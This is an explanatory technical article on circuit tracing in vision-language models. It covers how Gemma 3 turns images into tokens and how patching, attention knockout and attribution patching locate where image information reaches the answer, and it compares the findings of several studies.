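# Circuit tracing in vision-language models: how image and text tokens jointly produce an answer

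## What a vision-language model does with an image, and what a circuit is

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a park and ask how many dogs are in it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides them into three parts: a visual encoder that turns pixels into vectors, a language model that does most of the reasoning and writes the answer, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's vectors.

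Circuit tracing is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain how a network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. For a given task, researchers try to find the few parts that carry out the computation and the paths between them. They developed the method on text-only models. In a vision-language model, they also need to trace how a picture and a sentence, which start out as very different kinds of data, combine into one answer.

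### From pixels to image tokens

Researchers have traced Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google DeepMind, in more detail than any other vision-language model. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave it a photograph of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". A correct continuation is "Mars".

Software first resizes the photograph to 896 × 896 pixels. The image encoder is a version of SigLIP, a network of about 417 million parameters originally trained to match pictures with captions. It cuts the photograph into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and represents each patch as a vector of 1,152 numbers. According to the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page, these vectors then pass through 27 layers, each of which can update every patch's vector with information from all the others. A pooling step averages each 4 × 4 block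 of neighbouring vectors, which leaves a 16 × 16 grid of 256 vectors. As *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, a linear projection then converts these to the width that the language model uses, which is 2,560 numbers in the 4B model.

The resulting vectors are the image tokens. A text token is a word or piece of a word, and the model looks up its starting vector in a vocabulary of 262,144 entries. An image token has no entry in that vocabulary, and the encoder computes its vector anew for each image. Each image token corresponds to a 56-by-56-pixel square, but after 27 layers have mixed information across positions, its content may come from anywhere in the image.

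Google kept the encoder frozen while training the language model, and the 4B, 12B and 27B versions share the same encoder, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Because the encoder's resolution is fixed, small objects can vanish and text can become unreadable in large or elongated pictures. Google therefore added an optional step, Pan & Scan, which cuts such pictures into crops and encodes each one separately, adding 256 tokens per crop. Tracing is simpler with square pictures and Pan & Scan turned off.

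### Inside the decoder

The image tokens now join the tokens of the prompt in one sequence, which enters the decoder, a stack of 34 layers. At every position in the sequence the decoder keeps a running vector of 2,560 numbers, the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite this vector. They add to it, in two steps, which look like this if one leaves out some rescaling:

$$u_i = x_i + \sum_h a_h(x)_i, \qquad x_i' = u_i + m(u_i)$$

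Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ when it enters the layer, $a_h(x)_i$ is what attention head $h$ adds there, and $m$ is the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) block.

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector computed at one position with "key" vectors computed at the positions it can attend to, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add a mix of "value" vectors from the same positions. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It passes the vector there through 10,240 hidden units, called neurons, and adds the result back at that position. Attention heads are therefore the only way the photograph can affect the computation at the word positions.

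After the last layer, the decoder multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score, a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Tracing studies often track a logit difference, here the score for "Mars" minus the score for "Earth", because it isolates the choice of planet from other factors that make a word likely. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head and each MLP block contributed to that difference.

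Yang and colleagues incorrectly give the decoder 34 attention heads, apparently confusing heads with its 34 layers. The architecture section of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* has no head count, but the configuration in the Gemma documentation sets 8 heads per layer, each 256 numbers wide, with 4 sets of keys and values that the heads share in pairs. The parameter count in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* supports this configuration. With these settings, each layer has about 15.7 million attention weights and 78.6 million MLP weights. The 34 layers total 3,209 million parameters, exactly the figure Google reports for the parameters outside the embeddings and the encoder. With 34 heads of the same width per layer, the total would exceed 4.3 billion. The error does not affect the graphs of Yang and colleagues, which do not use heads as nodes, but it matters for ranking heads, since the model has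 272 in total, 8 in each of its 34 layers.

The paths information can take also depend on the range and direction of attention. In 29 of the 34 layers, attention reaches back only 1,024 tokens, while in the other 5 it spans the whole input. This limit makes no difference with one picture and a short prompt, which together take up fewer than 300 tokens, so every layer can carry information from the picture to the answer. The direction of attention matters more. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) describes how image tokens exchange information in both directions, while text tokens receive it only from earlier tokens. If the photograph comes first, nothing from the prompt can reach the image positions, so the decoder computes the same 256 residual streams for the Mars photograph whatever the question is, and any processing specific to the question has to happen at the text positions.

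*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) divides such a sequence into three kinds of position. The data positions hold the content, either a picture or an equivalent text. The query positions hold the question or instruction. The generation position, or more plainly the answer position, is the last one, from which the model predicts the answer. In the example, the 256 image tokens are the data, the words of the prompt are the query, and the final token, "planet", is also the answer position, where the model has to predict "Mars".

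### Pictures in the sequence and pictures beside it

Gemma 3's single-sequence design comes from PaliGemma, an earlier Google model. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes the same linear layer, which projects the image encoder's output to the width of the text embeddings so that the two can form one sequence. All three models that Nikankin and colleagues studied (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) are built this way.

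Other designs keep the image out of the text sequence. BLIP, a model for captioning and question answering, has a question encoder that attends to the image through cross-attention, with queries computed from the text and keys and values computed from the image encoder's 577 output vectors. T5Gemma 2 is an intermediate case. Its encoder processes image and text tokens together, and each decoder block then attends to the encoder's final states.

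The choice affects what a researcher has to trace. With BLIP-style cross-attention, the language model leaves the image encoder's vectors unchanged, so a researcher can concentrate on what the text positions take from them and when. In Gemma 3, each image token has its own residual stream through all 34 layers, and the decoder's attention heads and MLP blocks keep updating it, so some of the visual processing happens in the language model. That leaves more to trace, but the same tools work at image and text positions.

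### Circuits, features and superposition

A circuit is a small set of model parts, with the connections between them, that carries out one task. It can be drawn naturally as a graph in which the nodes are the parts and each edge is the effect of one part on another. Authors differ on what counts as a part, so the meaning of "circuit" varies too.

For Nikankin and colleagues, a node is a whole attention head or a single MLP neuron at a particular position. They score every such component over many prompts and keep the top few per cent, so their circuit describes a task in general and leaves the edges implicit. Yang and colleagues start from one input. Their nodes are the input tokens, the features active at each layer and position, and the candidate answers, and each edge measures the direct contribution of one node to another. The resulting attribution graph has too many nodes to read, so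 people group features with similar roles, and they call the simplified graph the circuit. A finding about "the counting circuit" in one sense does not necessarily hold in the other.

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents one recognisable thing, such as a planet's disc or the digit 3. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons are harder to interpret than features, even though the network already comes divided into them. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

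A small case shows how that can work. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, and the features lie 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The first neuron now changes with all three features and the second with two, so neither has a single meaning. Yet if only $f_1$ is active, projecting the activation onto $f_2$ or $f_3$ gives −½, and a threshold at zero removes the false signal. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ occur together, however, each registers at only half strength. The arrangement is therefore useful as long as features are rare, and most are. Few pictures contain Mars, for example. Yang and colleagues train transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for the MLP blocks, to recover features of this kind.

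### Correlation and intervention

If a small classifier, called a probe, is trained on the decoder's activations and can tell pictures of Mars from pictures of Earth, then the activations contain information that distinguishes the two. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeat an older argument that a probe cannot show whether the model uses that information. An attention map has a similar weakness. It records how much weight a head gave to each position, but the vectors the head read from those positions may have been negligible, or later layers may have cancelled them.

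Causal evidence requires an intervention: change something inside the model, leave the rest alone, and see whether the answer moves. Palit and colleagues did this with BLIP on questions about colour. They multiplied the image vectors by random noise until the answer went wrong, then copied a single activation from the undisturbed run into the disturbed one, and measured what share of the lost probability came back:

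$$\Gamma = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

On average over 200 examples, restoring an activation had much effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the answer decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that the image may play no part until late in the computation, or that the late layers may override earlier ones that matter a little. So an intervention gives better evidence than a probe, but its results still need interpreting. Restoring one activation at a time is also a poor test if the information is spread over many.

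Its authors describe that experiment as the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. The 2025 review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* covered five techniques then in use, including probing, activation patching and sparse autoencoders, but its abstract does not mention circuit tracing. Circuit tracing began in text models in March 2025, when Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with more interpretable components and drew attribution graphs of the result. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library in May 2025. Yang and colleagues extended that library to Gemma 3 and in February 2026 published what they describe as the first circuit-tracing framework for vision-language models.

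### What images make harder

In a text model, a researcher can often guess what a feature represents from the words that activate it. An image token has no word attached, and it does not correspond to any one word in a written description of the same scene. Nikankin and colleagues therefore had to ignore position when they compared how a model processes a picture and a text. Their circuits for visual tasks contained 15 per cent of the model's components on average, compared with 7 per cent for the textual versions. They attribute the difference to the larger number of image tokens.

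Many of those tokens are also nearly redundant. A photograph of Mars may contain dozens of patches of the same rust-coloured surface. If you remove one, the others still supply the planet's colour, so each patch can look unimportant on its own even if together they determine the answer. Yang and colleagues also often found many near-duplicate visual features active in a single graph. They suspect this is partly because their transcoders treat each layer separately.

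Information at a text position can only have come from that position or earlier ones. In Gemma 3, however, image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so information at an image position may have come from any part of the picture, either in the decoder or already in the encoder. Finding a feature at the token for the top left corner therefore does not establish that the top left corner caused it.

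The encoder finishes its 27 layers before the decoder starts. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) gives an idea of how much those layers contribute. It measures, in nats (a unit of information), how much a picture helps a model predict the text that goes with it. A small decoder with a frozen encoder reached 0.70, while decoders without one reached 0.04 to 0.07. But the 12B model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which has no separate vision encoder, scores between 0.53 and 0.76 on the same measure, depending on the version and settings. A decoder trace could reach all of the visual processing in such a model.

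In Gemma 3 it does not. If the encoder drops a small object, no circuit in the decoder will explain the wrong answer. If the encoder has already recognised Mars, the decoder's circuit may do little more than look up a name. The encoder can be studied separately, and *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on two of its layers. But the graphs of Yang and colleagues begin at the 256 image tokens and don't explain how those tokens were produced.

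## Choosing image pairs and finding where image information reaches the text

To trace an answer, researchers need a question the model answers well and two pictures that lead to different answers. They can then copy activations from one picture's run into the other's and see which token positions carry the difference at each layer.

### Choosing a question

If a model mostly guesses on a task, there is little to trace. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used simple pictures of coloured shapes and asked what the shape was (recognition), where it was in the picture (localization), or where it was relative to a second shape (relations). Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 100 per cent on all three tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, scored 28.5 per cent on relations, close to the 25 per cent expected from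 guessing among four answers, so interventions on that task could reveal little about the model.

A model can also score low because its answers are in a different format from the dataset's. Palit and colleagues chose colour questions for BLIP because it answered 80 per cent of them correctly, compared with 26 per cent for locations and 3 per cent for counts. But BLIP tended to write digits where the dataset used number words, so the low score for counts is partly due to this mismatch.

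The answer should be a single token, because these methods measure next-token scores. "Baseball bat" takes two tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, so Salazar and colleagues scored only the first. When they used photographs, they also started the model's reply with "It is a" so that the next word would name an object. Capitalisation also matters. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5-13B the lower-case form of the answer became probable around the middle layers and was then replaced by the capitalised form. Tracking only the capitalised form would therefore make the answer seem to emerge in a later layer than it does.

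Checking what the model would actually write is also useful. When Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen for the position of a single shape, its most probable next word was "center" for 184 of 400 pictures, although the shape was never in the centre. They still recorded 100 per cent accuracy because they compared only the four permitted answers, and the right one always ranked highest among those.

Token positions have to match between the two runs. They do in Gemma 3 if the prompt is the same, because it encodes every image as 256 tokens. In models such as LLaVA-1.6, the number of image tokens depends on the resolution, so both images should have the same dimensions.

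Finally, the answer has to depend on the picture. The usual check is to run the prompt without the picture. Salazar and colleagues substituted a black image, and Qwen's accuracy on the shapes fell to about 25 per cent, which is chance. On questions about two objects in photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, it fell from 76.8 to 36.6 per cent, still above chance. Apparently, either some of those answers could be guessed from the text, or the four answers were not equally common.

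A second check is to run the prompt with a picture that calls for a different answer, which the model should then give. In one respect this is a better test than using a black image, which is unusual and which the model may handle oddly. Salazar and colleagues kept only pairs where the model answered correctly for both pictures.

### Making the counterfactual

In their BLIP experiment, Palit and colleagues tried noise factors from 0.1 to 30 for the noisy runs and chose 5, which disturbed the answer without making recovery impossible. They could not explain why more noise did not always disturb the answer more.

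Adding noise to image vectors is a problem because the decoder has only ever received vectors that an encoder computed from a picture. Suppose the entries of an image vector have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a researcher adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $3\sigma$. The result is about $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.2$ times as long as the original, and the cosine between the two is about 0.32. Normalisation inside the decoder can correct the length, but noise still makes up nine tenths of the squared length. No photograph would produce such a vector, so the later layers may respond in ways they never do in normal use. A component can then look important because it helps the model recover from the noise.

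*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) proposed using pairs of real pictures that differ in one element of meaning, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. It tested both these pairs and noise on BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only the last MLP layers seemed to matter when noise was used, but the middle layers also mattered with the picture pairs. This suggests that the late-layer result of Palit and colleagues was at least partly a product of the noise.

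Golovanevsky and colleagues note that studies of text models had already found middle layers important. This is weak support for their reading, since a vision-language model might work differently. Their other check is more convincing. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to edit one element of a picture, and the resulting pairs gave much the same pattern as the photographs.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still adds Gaussian noise at $3\sigma$ to every image token, which brings accuracy down to chance.

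Two photographs rarely differ only in the animal they show, because the background changes too. Drawn shapes are easier to control. Salazar and colleagues changed a circle to a square and kept its colour and position the same. For left-right questions about photographs, they mirrored the image, which keeps all the objects but changes nearly every image token. Mirrored pairs are therefore useful for following "left" and "right" through the layers, but not for finding which part of the picture affected the answer.

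A counterfactual prompt picked at random is easy to find but can differ from the original in too many ways. If one prompt asks for the colour of a car and the other for the name of a city, a copied activation carries the topic and the expected kind of answer along with the fact under study. The tokens probably won't line up either. Golovanevsky and colleagues reduced these problems in their text experiments by keeping the question and replacing only its two answer options with random ones of the same token length.

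Changing the prompt makes sense when studying the prompt's influence. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) used the same picture with two prompts, one asking for an answer from the picture and the other for an answer from prior knowledge. It then copied activations at the last position between the two runs, in both directions. In a model like Gemma 3, with the picture first, the image positions have identical activations in both runs, so researchers can't use such a pair to study those positions.

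### Patching groups of tokens

Activation patching copies internal activations from one run into another. Researchers patch whole groups of tokens at once to find where the image information is. In a hypothetical experiment with 100 pairs of images, each original shows a circle, each counterfactual shows a square, and the prompt is always "What is the shape of the object?"

1. Run the model on both pictures of every pair, and check that it answers "circle" and "square".
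2. During the run on the square, save the residual stream at every position after every layer.
3. Run the model on the circle again, but stop after layer 10 and replace the vectors at all image positions with the saved ones from the square.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the answer.

Suppose the answer changes to "square" in 82 of the 100 pairs. The overwrite rate for the image group at layer 10 is then 0.82, so in most pairs the later layers still depend on the image positions for the shape. The researcher repeats the measurement for each layer, and for the question tokens and the answer position as separate groups.

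Two of the results are known in advance and therefore useful for checking the code. Replacing all image tokens before the first layer is the same as swapping the pictures, so the rate must be 1. Replacing the vector at the answer position after the last layer must also give a rate of 1, because the model computes the scores from that vector alone.

If the information passes through the question, the rate is high for the image group in the early layers, then for the question group, and finally for the answer position. If the information goes directly from the image to the answer position, the image group's rate stays high until the answer position's rate rises, and the question group's rate stays near zero throughout.

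The rate counts only changed answers, so it misses partial effects. Salazar and colleagues instead used a restoration score similar to the one for BLIP. It divides the rise in the counterfactual answer's probability after patching by the rise from swapping the images themselves.

Another option is the logit difference, here the score for "circle" minus the score for "square". If the difference is +4 for the circle image, −3 for the square image and −1.6 after patching, the patch has moved it from +4 by 5.6 of the 7 points between the two images, or 80 per cent.

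The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment, Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen a picture of random noise and patched in the question tokens' activations from a real picture. Qwen then answered "center" for 399 of 400 pictures. The restoration score was 0.08, which looks like failure, yet the correct direction outranked the three wrong ones every time. A logit difference between correct and wrong directions would have shown this ranking but hidden that the model was about to write something else.

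Researchers can patch units as small as a single feature in the same way, but groups of tokens are a good place to start because changing one of many near-duplicate image tokens may have no effect.

### Blocking attention

Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced for text models in 2023, stops one group of tokens from attending to another. Before a head turns its match scores into weights, the researcher sets the scores for the forbidden pairs to minus infinity:

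$$s_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for } i \in \text{receiving group},\; j \in \text{source group}$$

A knockout sets the weights for those pairs to zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. If a head at the answer position gave 30 per cent of its attention to the image, knocking out that attention multiplies its other weights by 1.43.

Patching tests whether the model takes a piece of information from certain positions in an otherwise ordinary run, while a knockout tests whether the model can still produce the answer without a particular connection. If there is a second route, the answer can stay the same even when a knockout blocks the route that the model normally uses.

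Zhang, Yadav and colleagues applied knockouts to four LLaVA models. They took six types of question, averaging 920 questions each, from GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs, and used only those the model had answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked a connection in a window of nine layers around that layer and measured the relative change in the answer's probability.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the question tokens from attending to the image had the largest effect. In roughly the first five layers, this cut the answer's probability by about 60 per cent on average. A second, smaller drop occurred around layer 10, about 21 per cent for four of the question types and less for the other two. Stopping the answer position from attending to the question mattered mainly in the middle layers, where it cut the answer's probability by up to about 30 per cent.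 Stopping the answer position from attending to the image had almost no effect, apart from a slight one on open questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues then used the dataset's object outlines to block parts of the picture separately. Blocking patches outside the objects named in the question caused most of the first drop, and blocking the objects themselves caused most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first receive information from the picture as a whole and then from the relevant objects. Alternatively, the early layers may use background patches for something less specific, since a knockout there also disrupts everything that follows.

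### Early or late

On this account, image information reaches the question within the first third of the decoder. *Process-then-Retrieve*, an ICLR 2026 abstract, puts this much later, with early layers working on the text and only the final layers retrieving anything from the image. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the full version and uses 100 to 200 images per analysis. Its main model is PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers and takes 1,024 image tokens in these experiments.

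In their central experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues took activations from layers 2–4 and wrote them over those in layers 15–17 of the same run. They measured the change in the model's output as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.20 when they overwrote the image tokens and 34.23 when they overwrote the text tokens. They infer that image representations barely change through the decoder and aren't used until the last layers.

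That conclusion does not follow from the numbers. Overwriting the image tokens would have just as little effect if the image information had already moved to the text positions by layer 15. Overwriting them in the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which fits reading in the middle of the decoder better than reading at the end. Patching the text group was also bound to cause a large change, because the group included the position that produces the answer, and the patch replaced a nearly finished answer there with a state from layer 2, 3 or 4.

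Their attention figures are also hard to use. The last token's reported average weight on an image token peaks at 0.0013, in layer 16. Over 1,024 image tokens that adds up to 1.33, but one head's weights cannot sum to more than 1, so either the averaging or the token count must differ from the description. Averages per token are misleading here anyway, because a large group of tokens can receive most of the attention while each token gets little. In Qwen2-VL-2B, one of their two other models, text tokens gave more weight on average to an image token (0.0032) than to another text token (0.0012), the reverse of the pattern in PaliGemma.

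Shanbhag and colleagues also suppressed the attention heads that attended most to the image. With 20 heads suppressed, another model judging PaliGemma's captions accepted 66 per cent of them, down from 83 per cent with none suppressed. The question-answering score was 68 per cent with either no heads or 20 suppressed, and 72 per cent with 5 or 10. The samples were small, so this four-point difference could easily be chance.

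There is also direct evidence that image representations change in useful ways. Nikankin and colleagues found that image representations come to resemble those of equivalent text only in the later layers, too late to help the tokens that follow. Copying the late versions back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between visual and textual tasks, on average, which would not have happened if the late and early versions were the same.

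In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for video. They applied the decoder's final output matrix to the image positions at every layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which words the vectors there were closest to. The names of objects and actions became readable only in the middle to late layers. This evidence is correlational, and a vector can carry information well before it resembles a word. The result is therefore compatible with early transfer in LLaVA, where question tokens may pick up visual information in a form that the logit lens cannot decode.

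They also tested which video tokens the answer depends on by replacing selected tokens with the average of the image vectors from 10,000 photographs, which removes the content without adding noise. In the video-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT, replacing the tokens inside the relevant object's outline (354 on average) reduced accuracy on open questions from 100 to 17.3 per cent, while replacing 900 random tokens reduced it to 89.3 per cent. In the video-trained LLaVA-OneVision, replacing the object tokens reduced accuracy only to 60.8 per cent.

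Part of that difference comes from how Zhang, Zhao and colleagues selected the questions, since they kept only those the model got wrong once they masked the object. The comparison still shows that the information is concentrated at the object's own positions, but the 83-point drop may not be typical of video questions. The selection has less effect on another result. When they filled the object's positions with the embedding of its name, such as "towel", accuracy recovered from 17.3 to 82.9 per cent, and a wrong name made it worse.

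Frame order seems to matter less than one might expect of a video model. On questions the models had previously answered correctly, playing the frames backwards cut accuracy to about 54 per cent in two LLaVA-OneVision models and to 79 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL. Swapping nearby frames lowered the LLaVA models' accuracy by only about 3 points. In its final test, *CircuitProbe* strengthened the attention heads that spread their attention over many frames. The largest gain on TempCompass, a test of temporal understanding, was 2.4 points, for Qwen2.5-VL with heads in layers 20–25. Strengthening heads in most other layer ranges produced no gain or a slight loss.

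### Through the question or straight to the answer

The studies disagree more sharply about the route image information takes to the answer. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that it passes through the question tokens. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, had reached the opposite conclusion for object identification. According to Salazar and colleagues, blocking the last token from attending to the image reduced performance in that study. Basu and colleagues, in work from the same year on how these models store and transfer facts, also reported that the last token draws on image positions.

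Salazar and colleagues used group patching to test whether the answer follows the image or the question tokens. In their simplest test, they ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one picture and replaced the question tokens' activations at every layer with those from a run on the counterfactual picture, so that the image and the question tokens supported different answers. For relations, the answer followed the question tokens in 98 per cent of cases with shapes and 91 per cent with photographs. For recognition, it followed the image in 100 per cent of cases with shapes and 97 per cent with photographs. For localization, it followed the image with shapes, but followed the question tokens in 90 per cent of cases with photographs.

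Patching one layer at a time gave results consistent with this. For relations, the effect moved from the image tokens to the question tokens in the intermediate layers, and then to the answer position. For recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer. Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters showed the same difference between tasks.

The prompt can also change the route. When Salazar and colleagues added the possible answers to the recognition prompt, patching the question tokens began to change the model's answer. Rewording the question did not have this effect. The model may be using the listed words as a place to match the picture against each candidate. This helps to explain the earlier results, because three of the six question types that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used contain the options, as in "wood or metal?"

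Even in recognition tasks, the question tokens contain the answer. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise and patched in the question-token activations from a run with the real picture, Qwen identified every shape and 82 per cent of the objects in photographs. The model can thus answer from the question tokens when the picture is uninformative, but it does not use the answer they contain when the picture supports another one.

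Image information on the "direct" route may pass through a chat model's formatting tokens, such as those marking where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Salazar and colleagues left these tokens out of all three groups. If the image information passed through the ones just before the answer, patching would still show a strong effect for the image and none for the question. They raise this possibility when discussing one of their knockouts, but it applies to the patching results too.

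### How far model, task and method explain the disagreement

Salazar and colleagues also ran knockouts at all layers in three models. These suggest that the choice of model matters more than their patching results alone would imply. The table shows some of their results, with changes in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Normal accuracy (%) | Answer cannot attend to image | Question cannot attend to image | Answer cannot attend to question |
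|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | Qwen3-VL-4B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | InternVL3.5-4B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.0 | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |
| Localization, shapes | Qwen3-VL-4B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | InternVL3.5-4B | 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 | −9.0 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.8 | −5.5 | −49.5 | −47.2 |
| Relations, COCO photographs | Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.8 | +1.6 | −27.5 | +0.7 |
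| | InternVL3.5-4B | 73.9 | −0.7 | −23.4 | −3.4 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.2 | −0.9 | −26.1 | −22.7 |

Qwen and InternVL recognise shapes whichever connection is missing, but LLaVA's accuracy falls to 24.5 per cent without the connection from image to question, the same as with no image. This agrees with the findings of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, who studied only LLaVA models. It fits poorly with the claim by Salazar and colleagues that LLaVA's patching results follow the same overall pattern as Qwen's, with the information used for recognition going directly from image to answer. LLaVA may need the question tokens to receive some image information before the answer position can use the rest, but nobody has tested this.

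The task matters too, since Qwen uses different routes for recognition and relations under the same method. Salazar and colleagues also use differences in task to explain two other recent results. Kang and colleagues asked whether a dog was left or right of a cat and found the information at the text tokens. Cui and colleagues asked for the colour of a particular square and found that the last token could take it from the image.

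Differences in method explain another part of the disagreement. Patching shows that Qwen uses the direct route for recognition, although the knockouts alone suggest that it never needs that route. The measures also differ. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues report relative changes in probability. A 30 per cent drop from 0.90 leaves an answer at 0.63, still the most probable, so accuracy would not change.

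None of this fully explains the result of Neo and colleagues. Golovanevsky and colleagues list that work among studies of LLaVA-1.5, and Neo and colleagues used knockouts, so they used the same type of model and method as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues. The most likely remaining explanation is the task. But Salazar and colleagues also tested recognition in LLaVA-1.5, and blocking the direct route lowered the score by half a point. They used drawn shapes, whereas Neo and colleagues used photographs, and the published LLaVA knockouts do not include the photographs.

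Training may also affect how image information reaches the text. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on images and text from the start with models that began as language models, and describes localized communication between image and text in the first kind. LLaVA started from a finished language model, so it belongs to the second kind. Gemma 3 is harder to place because its pre-training mixed images with text, but it relies on a separately trained image encoder. None of these tests of the two routes included Gemma 3, so anyone tracing it would need to patch the three groups of tokens on their own question before looking for heads or features along either route.

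## Finding the attention heads and neurons that do a task

Patching groups of tokens shows where the image information is at each layer, but not which attention heads and neurons use it. Patching each head and neuron separately would take too long. Gemma-3-4B has 272 heads and 348,160 MLP neurons, and each can matter at one token position but not another. With 270 tokens, enough for a picture and a short prompt, that makes about 94 million combinations of component and position, each needing its own run of the model. At 100 runs per second, one pair of pictures would take almost 11 days.

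Even small text models have this problem. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP blocks (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching, an idea from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of the logit difference (LD) with respect to every activation in one backward pass. If a component has activation $a$ on the original input and $a'$ on the counterfactual, the estimated effect of patching it is

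$$\Delta \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a}$$

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for a picture of a circle and 5 for a picture of a square, and the logit difference falls by 0.1 for each unit of activation. The estimate is then 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3.

This is a first-order estimate, so it assumes the slope is constant from $a$ to $a'$. Suppose the logit difference rises one for one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. If the activation is 3 on the original picture and 0 on the counterfactual, patching lowers the logit difference by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the neuron looks irrelevant.

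Hanna and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the slope over several inputs between the counterfactual and the original, a technique called integrated gradients. Nikankin and colleagues use their method in this form:

$$E(u) = \left|\,(a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left.\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_u}\right|_{\,e' + \frac{i}{k}(e - e')}\right|$$

- $u$ is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one token position.
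- $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are its activations on the original and counterfactual inputs. For a head these are vectors, so the product is a dot product.
- $e$ and $e'$ are the input embeddings of the two prompts, meaning all the vectors that enter the decoder, including the image tokens.
- $k$ is the number of blended inputs, here 5. The first is one fifth original and four fifths counterfactual, and the last is the original itself.
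- The vertical bars remove the sign, so a component that works against the right answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

In the example of the flat slope, five blends might put the neuron at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first blend and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying this by the neuron's change of 3 gives a score of 0.6. This is below the true effect of 1, but the neuron now appears in the ranking, and more blends would bring the score closer to 1.

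The calculation takes six forward passes and five backward passes per pair of prompts, however many components the model has. Nikankin and colleagues average the scores over many pairs. With pictures, the method blends vectors rather than pixels, so most of the runs use image tokens that no photograph would produce. This is a milder version of the problem with adding noise.

### When the estimate fails

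*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared plain attribution patching with real patching in a text model. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the real effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Averaging the slope improves the estimates. On six language tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between their scores and real patching effects, and a lower one for the plain method. But on a task where the model must pick the correct one of two names, circuits chosen from either estimate preserved only about 60 per cent of the model's performance with logit difference as the measure, compared with more than 80 per cent for circuits chosen by real patching.

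Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the remaining error to the layers after the patched component. If $\delta$ is the change in activation, the error is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where $H$ describes how the slopes change as the activation moves, including the effects of every later layer. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost useless for predicting this error, with a correlation of 0.04.

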